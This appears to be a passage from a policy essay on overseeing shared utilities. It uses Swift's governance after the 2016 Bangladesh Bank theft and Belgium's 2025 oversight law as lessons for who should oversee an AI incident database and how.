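In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They used its Swift connection to send 35 payment instructions, worth almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept dollars. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. A misspelt name on a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka raised suspicion, and that money came back. The other $81 million went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos.

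Swift's network accepted the messages as genuine because they came from Bangladesh Bank's own system with valid credentials. The thieves had installed software there to hide the payments from the staff. Swift said that nobody had breached its network and that customers were responsible for securing their own computers. Bangladeshi police accused technicians working for Swift of leaving weaknesses when they connected the bank to a new payment system, but Swift denied this.

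Even if Swift was right, it was better placed than any one customer to spot the pattern. In January 2015, thieves had used a similar method to take about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador. Swift said it didn't learn of that theft until after the one in Bangladesh. If it had been told earlier, it could have warned Bangladesh Bank and every other customer. An AI incident database is supposed to provide the same kind of warning.

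The overseers could have recommended stricter rules for customers, but their reviews covered risks only "to the extent that they are under Swift's control", and they had no power to inspect a bank in Dhaka. Bangladesh Bank was an especially awkward case because it is a central bank, which supervises other banks but doesn't normally have a supervisor of its own.

Swift responded later in 2016 with its Customer Security Programme, a set of security controls for customers' own computers. Customers must declare whether they comply, and Swift later also required an independent assessment. The number of compulsory controls rose from 16 in the first version to 25 in the 2024 version. Overseers and the National Member Groups help review the controls each year.

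In 2024 the National Bank of Belgium reported that no customer incident involving a fraudulent Swift message had come to light since the start of 2021. This is encouraging, but the evidence came from Swift, which relies on banks to report their own incidents. The programme may also be only part of the reason, since banks had other reasons to improve their security after such a widely publicised theft.

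Swift also gave bank supervisors access to declarations from the banks they supervised. The National Bank of Belgium found that supervisors used this information less than the overseers had hoped. In some countries several authorities share responsibility for banks, so Swift struggled to find the right one. An AI identity register could have the same problem. It might show that a clinic is using a model version with a known flaw, but the clinic's regulator would still have to look at the record and act.

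### Belgium makes the oversight binding

In his December 2024 bill, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, the Belgian MP Van den Heuvel (2024) argued that this oversight rested mainly on non-binding norms and persuasion. He wrote that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some market infrastructures. The European Central Bank had already made its standards for important payment systems binding in 2014, and Belgium had done much the same for payment processors in 2017.

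The bill covered any provider established in Belgium that handles an average of at least a billion financial messages a year over three years. Swift averaged 11.2 billion a year from 2021 to 2023, so its traffic would have to fall by more than 91% before the bill no longer covered it. The National Bank of Belgium would designate each provider, give reasons for the decision and allow the provider at least six months to comply. The bank would also keep a public register of designated providers.

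A designated provider wouldn't need a licence, but it would have to meet duties based on nine PFMI principles, including those on governance, operational risk and fair access. It would also need the two-board structure that Swift has since adopted. The National Bank of Belgium could demand any Swift data it considered relevant to its oversight. Van den Heuvel modelled the bank's enforcement powers on those it already has over other financial firms, which include inspections and fines under Belgian banking law.

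Some MPs doubted that Belgium needed the law, according to the record of the finance committee's debates in *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025). One member, Lode Vereeck, asked what was wrong at Swift and later complained that nobody seemed to know what the bill was for. Swift's chief lawyer, Nathan Van De Velde, told the committee that the existing oversight was effective and that Swift would keep investing in its reliability with or without the bill. When pressed for an opinion on the bill, he said it wasn't Swift's place to judge it.

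Another member, Charlotte Verkeyn, objected to Article 39, which required the National Bank of Belgium's prior approval for strategic decisions without specifying which ones. The requirement could slow ordinary business, but it could also help in a dispute like the one over Iranian banks in 2018, because the Bank would have to either block a questionable decision or share responsibility for it.

The sceptics had a point, since no one in the debate cited a case of Swift defying its overseers. But the overseers would most need new powers during a crisis, when parliament would struggle to create them.

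Parliament approved the bill on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Linklaters' *Belgian Financial Legislation Tracker 2025* (2025). Vincent Versluys (2025), of the National Bank of Belgium, expected the Bank to designate Swift in 2026, after which the duties would fully apply. Swift's switch to a Supervisory Board that October fits this timetable, though it doesn't prove that the designation has taken effect.

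The law gives its powers only to the National Bank of Belgium. The other central banks still have to work by consensus, so the Bank of England would have to persuade the National Bank before it could force a change at Swift. The law also gives the National Bank no authority over Swift's customers abroad, such as the one in Dhaka that thieves attacked. If thieves attacked another customer, the National Bank could press Swift to enforce its security programme, but only the authorities in the customer's country could inspect the customer.

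### How overseers check a utility

Overseers need evidence beyond the operator's presentations. Under a 2012 CPMI-IOSCO framework, a financial market infrastructure publishes an explanation of how it follows each principle and reviews that explanation at least every two years. Clearing houses also publish standard figures every quarter, which allowed Huang and Takáts to compare many of them.

These disclosures make vague claims easier to spot, but the operator still describes itself. An assessor can use the same framework to rate an FMI on each principle:

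| Rating | What the assessor found |
|---|---|
| Observed | No problems, or only minor ones |
| Broadly observed | Problems that the FMI should fix by a set date |
| Partly observed | Problems that could become serious without prompt action |
| Not observed | Serious problems that need immediate action |

(A fifth rating covers principles that don't apply.)

Suppose an AI incident database publishes its criteria for admitting researchers but gives those it rejects no way to appeal. An assessor might rate it "broadly observed" on access and set a deadline for creating an appeals process. A rating of "not observed" would be more appropriate if the database's largest members were secretly deciding which researchers to admit.

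The international reviewers who check countries' written rules also look at what FMIs do in practice. In 2016 they examined ten derivatives clearing houses and found gaps, most notably in recovery planning and in managing credit and liquidity risk. A follow-up in May 2018 covered 19 clearing houses in 17 jurisdictions. Some still hadn't put all the necessary measures in place six years after the standards came out.

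The follow-up covered recovery plans, financial resources and liquidity stress tests. Four months later, Einar Aas defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing, where the margin model was a large part of the problem. A narrow review can be accurate and still give no warning of the next failure.

In 2022 the reviewers reported on cyber security at 37 financial market infrastructures (FMIs) in 29 jurisdictions. Their most serious concern was that a small number lacked adequate plans to resume critical operations within two hours of an attack. Such reviews give national authorities specific problems to fix, but the reviewers can't force a clearing house to change.

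A regulator with inspection powers can choose which files to read, interview junior staff and fine an operator that refuses to cooperate. But it has to use these powers early enough to prevent losses. Finansinspektionen issued its decision on Nasdaq Clearing more than two years after other members had lost money.

A sensible routine for overseeing an AI incident database would combine these tools. The operator would publish a yearly self-assessment with figures on delays, corrections and rejected applications. If Developer A had obtained 18 of the 20 delays it requested, as in the earlier example, the overseer would read a sample of those files. Every few years, reviewers from other countries would assess both the database and its overseer.

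### Who could oversee an AI utility

A national regulator could inspect and fine an operator in its own country if the legislature gave it those powers, but it may have less expertise. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, mostly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. A regulator can hire specialists, but it has to compete with AI companies for them. Foreign developers may also hesitate to report their failures to a database that a single government oversees.

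The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has some of the strongest powers over AI developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But these powers only cover companies that provide models, so the EU would probably need another law to properly oversee a non-profit that only records incidents or test results. Swift similarly fell outside regulators' formal powers. The Commission also promotes European AI companies, which could make foreign developers doubt its neutrality.

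The government institutes that test AI models have more technical experience. Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network does not include China and has no legal power to inspect a utility. Its members often need developers' permission to test unreleased models, so an institute might worry about losing that access if it criticised a registry those developers used.

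A group with one lead could combine the institutes' expertise with a regulator's powers.

| Possible overseer | Expertise | Legal power | Independence from industry | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Usually limited at first | Strong at home, if a law provides it | Depends on its funding and staff | Weak |
| EU AI Office | Growing | Strong over model providers, weak over a shared utility | Fairly good | Mixed |
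| Network of institutes | Strong | None | Moderate, since testers need access | Good among members |
| Group with one lead | Strong, if the institutes take part | Strong over the utility, if the lead has a law | Better, since industry must influence several governments | Potentially the best |

An oversight group led by the host country's regulator is the best choice for a utility that serves many countries. If an incident database were based in Canada, the Canadian regulator would lead the group under a law like Belgium's. Specialists from the testing institutes would do the technical work, senior officials from perhaps eight countries would decide on recommendations, and a wider forum would discuss them. If the operator refused to hand over the files on Developer A's delays, Canada could order it to.

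The group of eight should include countries whose people use AI heavily but whose companies don't build the leading models. Otherwise it would repeat the division in Swift's oversight, where India and China can comment on the conclusions but don't help decide them. Countries in the forum could at least elect two of the eight members and replace them every few years.

The Canadian law would also need a different kind of threshold from Belgium's. Belgium counts messages, which works because a busier network does more damage when it fails. If Canada counted incident reports, a database could drop out of oversight because developers had stopped using it, even though someone should then be asking why they stopped. The law could instead cover any database that a government relies on for reporting, or that several large developers have joined.

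Consensus is too slow for some decisions. If the database leaked a working attack on hospitals' AI agents, the Canadian regulator should be able to order it to shut down part of its system within hours, and explain the order to the other overseers the next day. The regulator should need the other overseers' agreement for anything permanent, such as changing who may join.

Even a well-designed group would have little power over a Californian developer that hid an incident. Canada could make the database's operator check reports more carefully, but American authorities would have to inspect the developer, just as Bangladeshi authorities had to deal with security in Dhaka.

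### When the overseer has its own interests

The United States is also relying on persuasion. The White House accord is voluntary, and so are the federal practices that say developers should report serious incidents to the government. Neither lets President Trump's AI task force, which set the accord's deadlines, fine a developer that doesn't report an incident.

Anthropic's October briefing to the White House shows both the value and the awkwardness of reporting to a government. The government could warn its agencies and look for similar problems elsewhere. But it was overseeing the response to an incident that had harmed some of its own agencies. It also wants American AI companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors, so it might prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet. A developer that was out of favour could fear that officials would publicise its report to punish it.

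In 1971, the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries capture their regulators. A company may gain or lose millions from a rule that costs each member of the public very little, so the company has far more reason to lobby. Regulators can also come to depend on the industry's knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators partly blamed the delegation to Boeing employees for the agency's failure to catch the aircraft's faults.

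Swift's oversight has smaller conflicts of the same kind. Van den Heuvel told the committee that he had worked out the bill in consultation with the National Bank of Belgium and Swift's management. Consulting them probably made the rules more workable, but it also gave Swift a chance to soften them. The bill also let independent members of the Supervisory Board work for a shareholder under certain conditions.

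The Supervisory Board also includes Burkhard Balz, according to Swift. Balz is the executive board member responsible for payments at Germany's Bundesbank, one of the central banks that oversee Swift. He may bring a public perspective to a board full of commercial bankers. But Bundesbank staff who assess Swift could be criticising their own boss's decisions, so the Bundesbank should keep him out of its oversight work.

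A lead overseer can also be too keen to keep the utility in its country. Van den Heuvel stressed that it was important to keep Swift in Belgium, and another MP asked whether Swift's Belgian base would be at risk without the law. If an AI utility threatened to leave Canada over a strict inspection, the regulator might back down to protect local jobs and influence.

Stigler's argument that industries tend to capture their regulators is a good reason to be careful about how a government oversees a utility, but it hardly justifies leaving the utility to its members, who have even more direct interests in its decisions. Several overseers are harder to capture than one, provided they can all see the evidence, so the lead overseer should share inspection reports with the whole group. It should also publish its recommendations and the operator's replies once any security flaws are fixed. Inspectors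 should change assignments every few years and wait before taking a job with a developer. The operator shouldn't be able to cut the overseer's budget.

When a utility has several overseers, each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. After the Bangladesh theft, supervisors had access to banks' security declarations, but many made little use of them. A group overseeing an AI utility should therefore give each task to a named authority. If Canada is responsible for checking delayed reports, for example, the other members should know when it last did so and what it found.
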